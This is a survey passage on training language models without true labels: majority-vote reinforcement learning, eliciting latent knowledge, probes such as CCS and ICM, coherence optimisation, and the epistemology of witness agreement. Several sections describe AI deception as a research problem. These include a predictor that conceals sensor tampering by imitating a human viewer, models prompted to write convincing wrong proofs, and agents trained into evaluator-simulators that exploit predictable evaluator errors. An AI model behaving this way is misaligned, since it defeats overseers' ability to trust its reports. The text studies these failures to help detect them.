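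Another way to prevent the collapse is to use a small number of true answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse and allowed improvement over three passes through the data. They could select easy problems without true answers by choosing those with the largest majorities.

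Training on a small test set did not cause the same collapse. On nearly all of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the model came to give the same answer every time it tried the problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues propose an explanation based on step 4. Once all the responses to a question agree, each reward equals the average, so the question no longer changes the model. A large dataset still contains questions on which the responses differ, and these continue to change the model.

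### How a wrong answer locks in

Training can entrench wrong answers to particular questions even while average accuracy improves. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked every question through training. Across three models and two sets of problems, 0.7 per cent of the questions went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6 per cent were solvable at first and became less so.

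The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8 per cent of questions for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of the questions reliably. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent because gains on other questions outweighed the losses.

Among the questions that Llama ended up getting worse at or never solved, the right answer won the vote about 58 per cent of the time early in training and almost never in the last third. Some of that decline is expected because these questions were chosen by their outcome, but Lin and colleagues also found that questions which got worse rarely recovered. Their method treats changes in the majority answer as a warning sign and weakens the reward while the changes continue. It also keeps a small reward for strong minority answers and often skips questions where a once-contested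 answer has become dominant. This reduced the share of questions Llama got worse at from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent without using true answers.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) go further and calculate before training which answer is likely to win. When two answers are nearly equally probable, either can win the first votes by chance, because the program samples only a few responses. Each win makes that answer more probable, and soon one leads by enough to win nearly every vote. Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in when one answer reaches 95 per cent probability. Among 1,792 questions on which training continued after lock-in, no other answer overtook the winner.

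In the simplest case, where training can adjust each answer's score separately, the runner-up wins with probability close to

P(*Z* > *g* / (σ√η)).

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable, *g* is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' initial probabilities, η is the size of each update, and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. If *g* is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins about 31 per cent of the time. Making the updates a quarter as large doubles *g*/(σ√η) and reduces the runner-up's chance to about 16 per cent. Smaller updates make the initial favourite more likely to win, even when it is wrong.

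A real model's answers share parameters, so an update to an unpopular answer can also shift the balance between the two most popular ones. The simple formula left out this effect and failed badly. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured in advance how updates to one answer affect the others, and used this to simulate how the answers' probabilities would change on 500 multiple-choice questions. Their predictions, fixed before training, beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

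The method predicts which answer will win, whether or not that answer is right. For one model, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so the forecasts could help a developer choose which questions should get a limited number of true labels. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that their probabilities are well calibrated. Long written solutions may behave differently, because the answers tested were single letters and the training left out some common restraints on large updates.

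### Adding outside evidence to the vote

Liao and colleagues tried to overturn wrong majorities by giving some responses more votes. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets more than one vote, for example five. In the example with 32 responses, suppose seven of the ten correct responses pass and so do two of the eighteen that share a wrong answer. The right answer then wins by 38 votes to 26.

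For the small mathematical model, this raised accuracy on AIME from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent, a gain of about one and a half problems out of 30. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent. The method did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The second model solved only 1.7 per cent of the AIME problems on its own, so it was not simply a better mathematician. Its judgements were only 73.2 per cent accurate, because it could mistranslate a solution into the code it ran. Giving extra votes to responses that passed worked more reliably than discarding those that failed.

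It also matters where in the process the tool is used. Results got worse when the model being trained could run code but training still rewarded agreement. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while checking the responses with a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent.

Shen and colleagues instead use a limited set of true answers to train a checker on separate questions, concentrating on cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. They then freeze the checker. During training on the new questions, it examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If neither passes, no response receives a reward. In one comparison, the labelled examples reduced the share of wrong answers the checker accepted from 52 to 18 per cent. The method improved on plain voting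 in all nine combinations they tested.

The audit also shows why the accuracy of the rewards can be misleading. In one run, about 94 per cent of the rewards were correct, partly because a wrong answer that loses the vote correctly receives 0 even when the winning answer is also wrong. But 82 per cent of the errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers, the kind of error that strengthens a false majority.

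### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Wilson and colleagues offer the best reply to all this, arguing that it is a mistake to study one question at a time. Training adds up the changes computed from each question in a batch and applies them to parameters that all the questions share. In the models they measured, with batches of at least 64 questions, less than 1 per cent of the change in a model's response to a question came from that question's own contribution.

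In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update from the votes was expected to make correct responses more likely on 82 per cent of them. Each wrong label affected its own question much less than the rest of the batch did.

To measure the effect of the wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes, *V*, with the update that true labels would give for the same responses, *T*:

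*V* = (1 − β)*T* + *E*,

where *E* is at right angles to *T*. The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. The length of *E* divided by the length of *T* is the *misdirection*, *m*. Shrinkage mainly slows learning down, whereas misdirection sends the model somewhere else. After 20 training steps, the votes delivered 98 per cent of the true update, and the misdirection of 0.24 turned it by about 14 degrees.

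Even many wrong labels can misdirect training only slightly if their errors are unrelated, because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit in the same correct direction, and 30 of them also contribute one unit of error. The combined error is about √30, or 5.5, if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 30 if they all point the same way, compared with a correct total of 100. With 10,000 questions and the same proportion of errors, unrelated errors fall to about half a per cent of the correct total, while shared errors remain at 30 per cent.

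Their general result for a batch of *B* questions is

*m*² = ε(*s*ₑ²/*s*ₜ²) · (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρₜ).

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, and *s*ₑ and *s*ₜ are the typical sizes of one question's error and its true update. The *coherence* of the errors, ρₑ, is the average alignment between errors on different questions, and ρₜ is the same quantity for the true updates. If ρₜ is positive, misdirection approaches ε(*s*ₑ/*s*ₜ)√(ρₑ/ρₜ) as the batch grows. This limit is zero for any ε when ρₑ is zero, but when ρₑ is positive, a larger batch cannot remove the misdirection.

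In the model Wilson and colleagues trained, the errors from voting were no more coherent than those of a random reward. To separate coherence from the error rate, they then corrupted true labels in two ways. In one version they reversed some rewards at random, and in the other they reversed a similar number by a shared rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short responses on every question. The last column gives the estimated cosine between the average update and the true one, where 1 means they point in the same direction and a negative value means they are more than 90 degrees apart.

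| Rewards | Share wrong (%) | Agreement with true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Reversed at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Reversed at random | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Reversed by shared rule | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Reversed by shared rule | 31.4 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 reflect estimation error, and the figure for 30.8 per cent was too noisy for a confidence interval. The result for random reversals also follows from a short calculation. If each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* with probability ε, its average value is (1 − 2ε)*r* + ε. Step 4 removes the constant ε, which leaves the original update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 30 per cent, the average update points the same way but is 40 per cent as large.

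Training on votes also corrected some wrong majority answers on questions outside the training data. Of 66 difficult problems where the original majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as expected from sampling again. This is compatible with the findings of Lin and colleagues, who trained on the same questions repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues expect such repetition to cause trouble because repeated errors can accumulate.

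### Where the reply stops

The agreement between votes and true labels holds for the next update from a given model. Small differences can add up over many updates, and errors at different steps did point slightly in the same direction. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, whereas training on true labels had raised it to 84.5. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap when measured after ten steps.

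The training runs used one model and were short. Twenty steps of 256 questions total 5,120, whereas the collapse on DAPO began after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions, at 16 per update. The DAPO batches were also smaller than the 37 to 66 questions at which Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the true update outweighs the part specific to each question. The models and data differed, so this comparison cannot explain the collapse. But giving the same answer to every question is a fully coherent error, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

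Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail where a model has absorbed a widespread misconception, since the same mistake would then affect many questions. A developer cannot detect this from the votes alone. Measuring the coherence of the errors requires comparing the update from votes with the one from true labels, which Wilson and colleagues had for every question they used.

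## Using consistency to find out what a model knows

A model may give a wrong answer because it has absorbed a misconception, or it may have the right information and report something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable model to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to find actions whose predicted footage looks good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong.

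"Believes" and "knows" refer loosely here to information the model uses to make its predictions, whether or not that information appears in its answers.

### The honest model and the human simulator

Suppose a thief empties a warehouse and leaves a photograph of full shelves in front of the security camera. A model with access to other sensors has detected the theft. If it is honest, it says that the shelves are empty, that someone took the goods, and that the camera is pointing at a photograph. A *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage, says that the shelves are full, that nobody took anything, and that the camera is showing the room.

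Both sets of answers are consistent, and asking more questions won't tell them apart. The human simulator's answers describe a possible world in which the footage is genuine, and a consistency check tests only relations that hold in every possible world. Checking probabilities doesn't help either, because if the imagined viewer's beliefs all come from one probability distribution, they obey every law of probability, however wrong they are about the warehouse.

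Real people contradict themselves, so a consistency check could catch a model that imitated a particular person exactly. But if developers penalised the contradictions, the model could avoid them by imitating a more careful viewer, and the photograph would fool that viewer too.

### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to ignore what the model says and look inside it. In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each yes-or-no question, the method records the activations once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". It subtracts the average of each group, so that the appended word itself leaves little trace. It then trains a *probe*, a simple function that turns activations into a probability. The probe gives *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the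 "No" version, and training minimises

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring one of the probabilities to be near zero. A probe that always returned zero would satisfy the second term but not the first. Both terms are zero only when one version gets probability 1 and the other gets 0, and neither term uses the correct answers.

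In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features satisfy this formula perfectly. A feature *h* can be anything that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. When *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the two sum to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. For *n* questions, 2ⁿ different sets of answers have zero loss, and the set with every true answer flipped is only one of them.

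The proof concerns the loss, and a real probe has less freedom. It is usually linear, so it can only weight and add the activations and cannot compute every feature. The feature it finds depends on which ones stand out in the activations, and truth might stand out without being the most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that experiments in the 2023 paper also got CCS to track whether a statement agreed with a character described in the prompt.

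Adding more rules helps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, trained a small network on the activations from several solutions to the same problem. Besides the CCS terms, they required solutions with the same final answer to get the same verdict, and exactly one final answer to be judged right. If ten solutions reach four different answers, these rules cut the possible sets of verdicts from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, the method chose the right answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solutions 80.0 per cent of the time. A majority vote scored 76.0 per cent, and the same network trained on true labels scored 83.2 per cent.

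Consistency still leaves four possible sets of verdicts. The method chooses among them using the activations and the number of solutions that reach each answer, since its best version adds up the scores of all the solutions that agree. The method fails whenever none of the ten solutions is right, because the rules assume that one is.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to solve the problem of arbitrary features by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from all the others. It uses a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text. For examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the score is

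*U* = α · Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*,

where *I* counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions come from simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right.

One of their examples has two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking a program's tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rule that exactly one claim in each pair is true leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them, such as the set that labels honesty and test-hacking as more harmless, score badly because no single idea of harmlessness predicts both labels. Of the other two, one labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the other labels lying and hacking that way. The model prefers the first because of what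 it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

With thousands of examples, no program can try every set of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent alternatives for the pair and prefers the one with the highest score.
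4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks during the search, so that early on it can escape from a bad start.

The developers then train the model on the final labels. Wen and colleagues tested this on four tasks: judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage of test items that the resulting Llama models got right. The reference labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they came from individual human annotators. The CCS figures are for a probe, using the best-performing layer and direction.

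| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

The results are remarkable for a method that uses no true labels, and Wen and colleagues say they doubted them at first. One co-author replicated the findings with different code and a different model. Human annotators scored only about 60 per cent on the blog posts, so their labels would have hidden an ability that the method brought out. The team also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained on professional human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and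 code.

Two further experiments suggest where the information comes from. When all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, so the search does not depend on lucky starting labels. Training on labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors gave worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are ones the model already tended to make.

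The logical rules matter less than predictability, but they still prevent the search from giving every example the same label. Without them, this almost always happened on Alpaca, much like the collapse under majority-vote rewards.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method, ICM, could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because what the model had learned about good poems did not favor mentions of the sun. The method can find a concept only if it is *salient*, meaning that it is a natural way for the pretrained model to sort the examples.

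### Stress tests

The sun poems show what happens when the desired concept is not salient. Canavan and colleagues studied cases where something else is more salient than truth. They tested probes such as CCS, and a method that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They used this method in place of ICM because earlier work had found that it was about as accurate and needed much less compute. They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from correct labels on a simple task, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers.

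The first test used pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, with an irrelevant feature added to one of them at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The effect on accuracy therefore seems to depend on how salient the feature is.

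The same thing happened with features that occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, the answers still followed political leaning more closely, except for some methods that combined many probes. The problem also affected easy-to-hard probes, even though their correct labels came from a task unrelated to politics.

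A second test measured how well each method could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when the training set was 99 or 100 per cent safe. The measure was the probability that a method scores a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use the training set, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

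The third test mixed arithmetic with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the arithmetic. A share of 50 per cent would mean the method was equally confident about both. Some methods ranked the arithmetic solutions well, but none got above 60 per cent.

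Combining methods helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems reliably. Some of the data were artificial, and ICM itself might have done better than its substitute. The team used true labels to decide which direction meant "true" for the unsupervised probes, so those probes did not fail by swapping true and false. In real use, a developer might not notice such failures, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the answers.

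### Coherence as joint predictability

The strongest theoretical case for coherence comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ as

χ = Σ log₂ P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁) = log₂ P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ).

This is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the answers together. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe them with a code based on the model's probabilities, so the most coherent set is also the most compressible. ICM's main term is a close variant in which the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the ones before it.

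Their example asks which sauce goes on burgers and which goes on fries. A model gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. If each question is answered separately, mustard beats mayonnaise on burgers by 0.35 to 0.3, and ketchup beats it on fries by the same margin. This misses the most coherent pair of answers, mayonnaise on both, which has probability 0.3 compared with 0.175 for each other pair.

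The method looks for coherent answers by starting with any complete set of answers, then repeatedly picking a question and drawing a new answer to it given the current answers to the others. Qiu and colleagues tried a faster variant on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using samples of 100 GSM8K questions. Average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.86 to 35.58 per cent over 40 rounds. On 200 held-out questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

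The runs also show the limits of the objective. Each run's best round averaged 45.90 per cent, about ten points above where the runs ended, although picking the best of 40 noisy measurements inflates the figure. Without the true answers, no one could have known which round to choose. In preliminary trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, which the team prevented by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context.

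A second experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, either honestly or under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A tiny model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. When it judged the solutions one at a time, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues then subtracted the separate scores from the score for the whole group:

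log P(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ) − Σ log P(*s*ᵢ).

This difference measures how much the solutions help to predict one another, and it was larger for the honest groups. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a deceptive argument has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with related work. The result is impressive for such a weak judge. They also claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful, which does not follow. Five solutions that all misuse a formula in the same way could predict one another very well, just as distances measured with a faulty ruler do. They acknowledge that the method might not detect deception that arises naturally, or deception that training has adapted to evade the method.

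Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can favour something other than truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose a setting where the effect was especially clear.

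### What the bound guarantees

Their theorems concern a learner who has *N* labelled examples and picks the set of answers with the best accuracy on them, minus a penalty for needing many bits to describe. A preliminary result shows the idea. If the true answers take *b* bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen answers have an accuracy of at least

1 − √((4*b* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*).

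For *N* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 80 per cent if the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe and about 94 per cent if it takes 100. The guarantee is therefore better when the *prior* (the probabilities on which the code is based) makes the truth easy to describe.

Theorem 5.5 asks which prior is best. Let *P* be the prior and *Q* any distribution over complete sets of answers, and write ℓ for log₂(1/δ). With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least

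E_Q[accuracy] − √(2ℓ/*N*) + √((2 + o(1))/(*N*ℓ)) · (H(*Q*) − KL(*Q*‖*P*)).

Here H(*Q*) is the entropy of *Q*, the average number of bits needed to describe a draw from *Q* with the best possible code. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the average number of extra bits needed with a code based on *P*. The o(1) term shrinks to zero. If *Q* is the distribution that generates the true answers, the bound is highest when *P* is as close to *Q* as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, because it has learned from the largest sample.

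They caution that a method that maximises a lower bound on accuracy need not be the most accurate, and that the best method in the worst case may do worse in typical cases. They have not compared coherence with other ways of penalising complexity.

The theorem also requires ℓ to be much larger than the average number of bits that *P* needs for a draw from *Q*, which the paper calls a strong assumption. This affects the theorem's main message, because it makes the term that depends on the prior, H(*Q*) − KL(*Q*‖*P*), always small compared with the penalty before it. The absolute value of that term cannot exceed the average number of bits. If *P* needs 1,000 bits and ℓ is 10,000, the learner needs 2 million labelled examples to bring the penalty down to 0.10, and the prior then moves the guarantee by at most about 0.01 in either direction.

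In both results, the labelled examples come from the same collection as the questions to be answered. These examples serve as anchors, which don't exist for questions that nobody can check. The experiments used only coherence, with no term for accuracy on labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this works because a trained prior already encodes its training examples, but they offer only a heuristic argument.

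### Whether pretraining removes the need for an anchor

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that pretraining already supervises the search, since a conspiracy theory contradicts so much of the pretraining text that it gets a low coherence score. They accept that this may not be enough to single out the truth.

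The answer moves the anchor from the labels to the pretraining text, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. People wrote most of the text before the model existed, often after observing the world, and the model cannot change it while choosing its answers. If the prior also stays fixed, as it does in ICM's search, the labels cannot alter the standard used to judge them. The standard is then structurally independent of the labels in a way that it isn't when a model trains on its own current votes. But their errors are not statistically independent, because a misconception repeated in the text is likely to appear in both the model's answers and the standard for judging them.

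Qiu and colleagues say that the prior need not be fully truthful, as long as the truth is easier to describe than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. This condition is too weak to ensure that the most coherent set is true. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.45 to a popular misconception, 0.30 to the truth, and 0.001 to each of 250 other sets of answers. The truth takes 1.7 bits to describe and an average draw takes 3.5, so the condition holds, but the misconception is still the most coherent set. One trusted answer to a question on which the misconception differs from the truth would be enough to reject it.

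How far pretraining can replace other anchors therefore depends on what the text contains. ICM beat human annotators at identifying who wrote blog posts, but many bloggers say who they are, so the internet plausibly contains the information the annotators lacked. The emptied warehouse is a harder case because text about full shelves on a security camera mostly comes from people who believed the footage. Their conclusion may be the most predictable one for a model trained on such text.

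### The impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always right during training. They represent the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which are *latent*, meaning that the evaluator cannot observe them directly. An agent is *honest* if it reports the value it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it reports the evaluator's best guess. An evaluation simulator is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

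Suppose engineers train an agent to say whether programs are correct, using programs simple enough that the engineers never misjudge them. An honest agent and one that predicts the engineers' verdicts would give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. Their answers would diverge after training, on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineers to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform optimally in training, it may produce either one.

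The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. If the engineers always miss a certain kind of bug, the agent gets more reward by calling programs with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable agent then becomes an evaluation simulator. If the mistakes are random, honesty may still get the most reward.

Consistency checks on the answers do not help the method choose as long as the evaluator's judgements are consistent, because both agents pass them. But the theorem says only that training may produce the simulator, not that it will, and it leaves room for two kinds of method. One gives feedback on the model's internal workings as well as its answers. CCS looks inside the model in this way, but its loss fits arbitrary features equally well. (Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the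 agent share the same set of variables. Without that assumption, it is harder even to say what an honest answer would be.)

The other kind of method prefers some agents over others that perform equally well. Coherence optimisation is of this kind because it favours the answers that are easiest to compress, so the theorem does not rule out that it finds the honest ones. Experiments would have to test whether it does. The usual benchmarks are not enough, because people already know the answers and may have written about them. A better test would use questions where the experimenters know the truth, the model has evidence of it, and the pretraining text contains only the mistaken human view.

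## What agreement among several agents shows

Most of the checks in the last three sections compared one model's answers with each other, so the same mistake could appear in all of them. A verifier can also ask several agents the same question and see whether they agree. Detectives and newspaper editors do this because people who are wrong for different reasons seldom give the same account.

### Independent witnesses and copied reports

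Suppose a witness would report a claim with probability *r* if it were true and *q* if it were false. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, if *n* witnesses all report the claim,

odds after the reports = odds before × (*r*/*q*)ⁿ.

The formula requires *conditional independence*, which means that one witness's report must not change the probability of another's, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false.

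Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness reports it with probability *r* = 0.8 if it is true and *q* = 0.4 if it is false. Each independent report doubles the odds, so five bring them to 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent. If four of the witnesses are only repeating what the first one told them, the five reports count as one, and the odds rise only to 2 to 9, a probability of 18 per cent.

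The verifier often doesn't know which of these situations it is in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the witnesses got the story from a single source. The table gives the probability (%) that the claim is true when every witness reports it.

| Witnesses | Certainly independent | One chance in ten of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 78 | 46 |
| 10 | 99 | 33 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 20 |

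In the last column, adding a fifth witness makes the claim more credible, but adding a twentieth makes it less credible. Even if the claim were true, twenty independent witnesses would all report it only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰), so a single shared source explains their agreement better. Police interview witnesses separately to make a shared source less likely, and some interactive proofs prevent two provers from communicating for a similar reason.

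### Whether agreement can create credibility

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that individually unreliable witnesses can establish a claim by independently telling the same story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he reasoned that false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two are unlikely to choose the same one.

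In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche (2010) considers a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, each equally likely to be guilty at first. Suppose each witness has one chance in five of knowing who did it and otherwise names a suspect at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 0.28 if he is guilty and 0.08 if he isn't, so each report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 3.5. The first such report raises the probability that he is guilty from 10 to 28 per cent, the second to 58, and the third to 83.

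Lewis held that each report must carry some weight of its own for this to work. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make truth-telling the only plausible explanation, even if no single report had any credibility. In the witness model he is wrong. If one report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, then *r* = *q* and each report multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand reports leave the probability where it was. Olsson (2002) proved in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that this holds whenever the reports are conditionally independent.

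A looser kind of independence gives BonJour part of what he wanted. Suppose two witnesses belong to the same organisation. There is one chance in ten that its members always name the culprit. Otherwise, each witness names one of the nine innocent suspects at random, without consulting the other. A single witness then names Smith with probability 0.1 whether or not he is guilty, so one witness's testimony is no evidence. But both name him with probability 0.1 if he is guilty and only 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 0.011, if he is not. Their agreement raises the probability of his guilt from 10 to 50 per cent, because two liars who each pick a name at random rarely pick the same one. The witnesses are still not conditionally independent, since either both are honest or neither is.

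Roche defends BonJour differently, reading him as requiring only that a single report leave the claim's probability at or below 50 per cent. A report that raised the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 per cent would qualify, and a second one like it would raise it to 90. BonJour's claim is true on this reading, but each report then provides a good deal of evidence, as Lewis held.

### Why coherence measures do not track truth

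Reports can support one another without being identical. For example, one witness might report that a suspect was at the scene, another that the suspect owned the right kind of gun, and a third that the suspect deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. Philosophers have tried to measure how well such claims cohere from the claims' probabilities alone. They hoped that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports would also be more likely to be true.

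Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure can have this property, and Erik Olsson proved a version of the same result in 2005. The suspects example illustrates Olsson's version. Two witnesses name Smith, and each either knows the culprit or guesses at random. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that Smith is guilty.

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
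|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 21 |
| 50% | 90 | 93 |

Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It gives 2 for the case with two suspects and 10 for the case with ten, so it ranks the ten-suspect agreement as more coherent. The first row of the table is a counterexample. A measure with the opposite ranking fails in the second row. Another well-known measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

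The two cases start from different prior probabilities, which might seem unfair. Bovens and Hartmann kept the prior probability fixed. Suppose three witnesses report three different claims. Let *a*ᵢ be the prior probability that exactly *i* of the claims are false, and let *x* = *q*/*r*. Then

P(all three true, given the reports) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³).

One set of claims has *a*₀ to *a*₃ equal to 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55, and another has 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. If the witnesses are poor (*x* = 0.8), the first set is more likely to be true, at 7.9 per cent against 7.3 per cent for the second. If the witnesses are good (*x* = 0.1), the second set is more likely to be true, at 65 per cent against 61 per cent for the first. A measure based only on the probabilities of the claims cannot give both rankings, because it does not depend on how good the witnesses are.

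Both proofs assume that the reports are conditionally independent, that each carries some weight, and that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Critics have questioned each assumption, as well as the list of things to hold equal in the comparison. Questioning the list is perhaps the safest reply, but it can become trivial, since holding enough things equal makes coherence track truth by definition. Others accept the theorems and defend a weaker link between coherence and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, under almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a measure that gives up two standard principles and reports that it outperforms its rivals.

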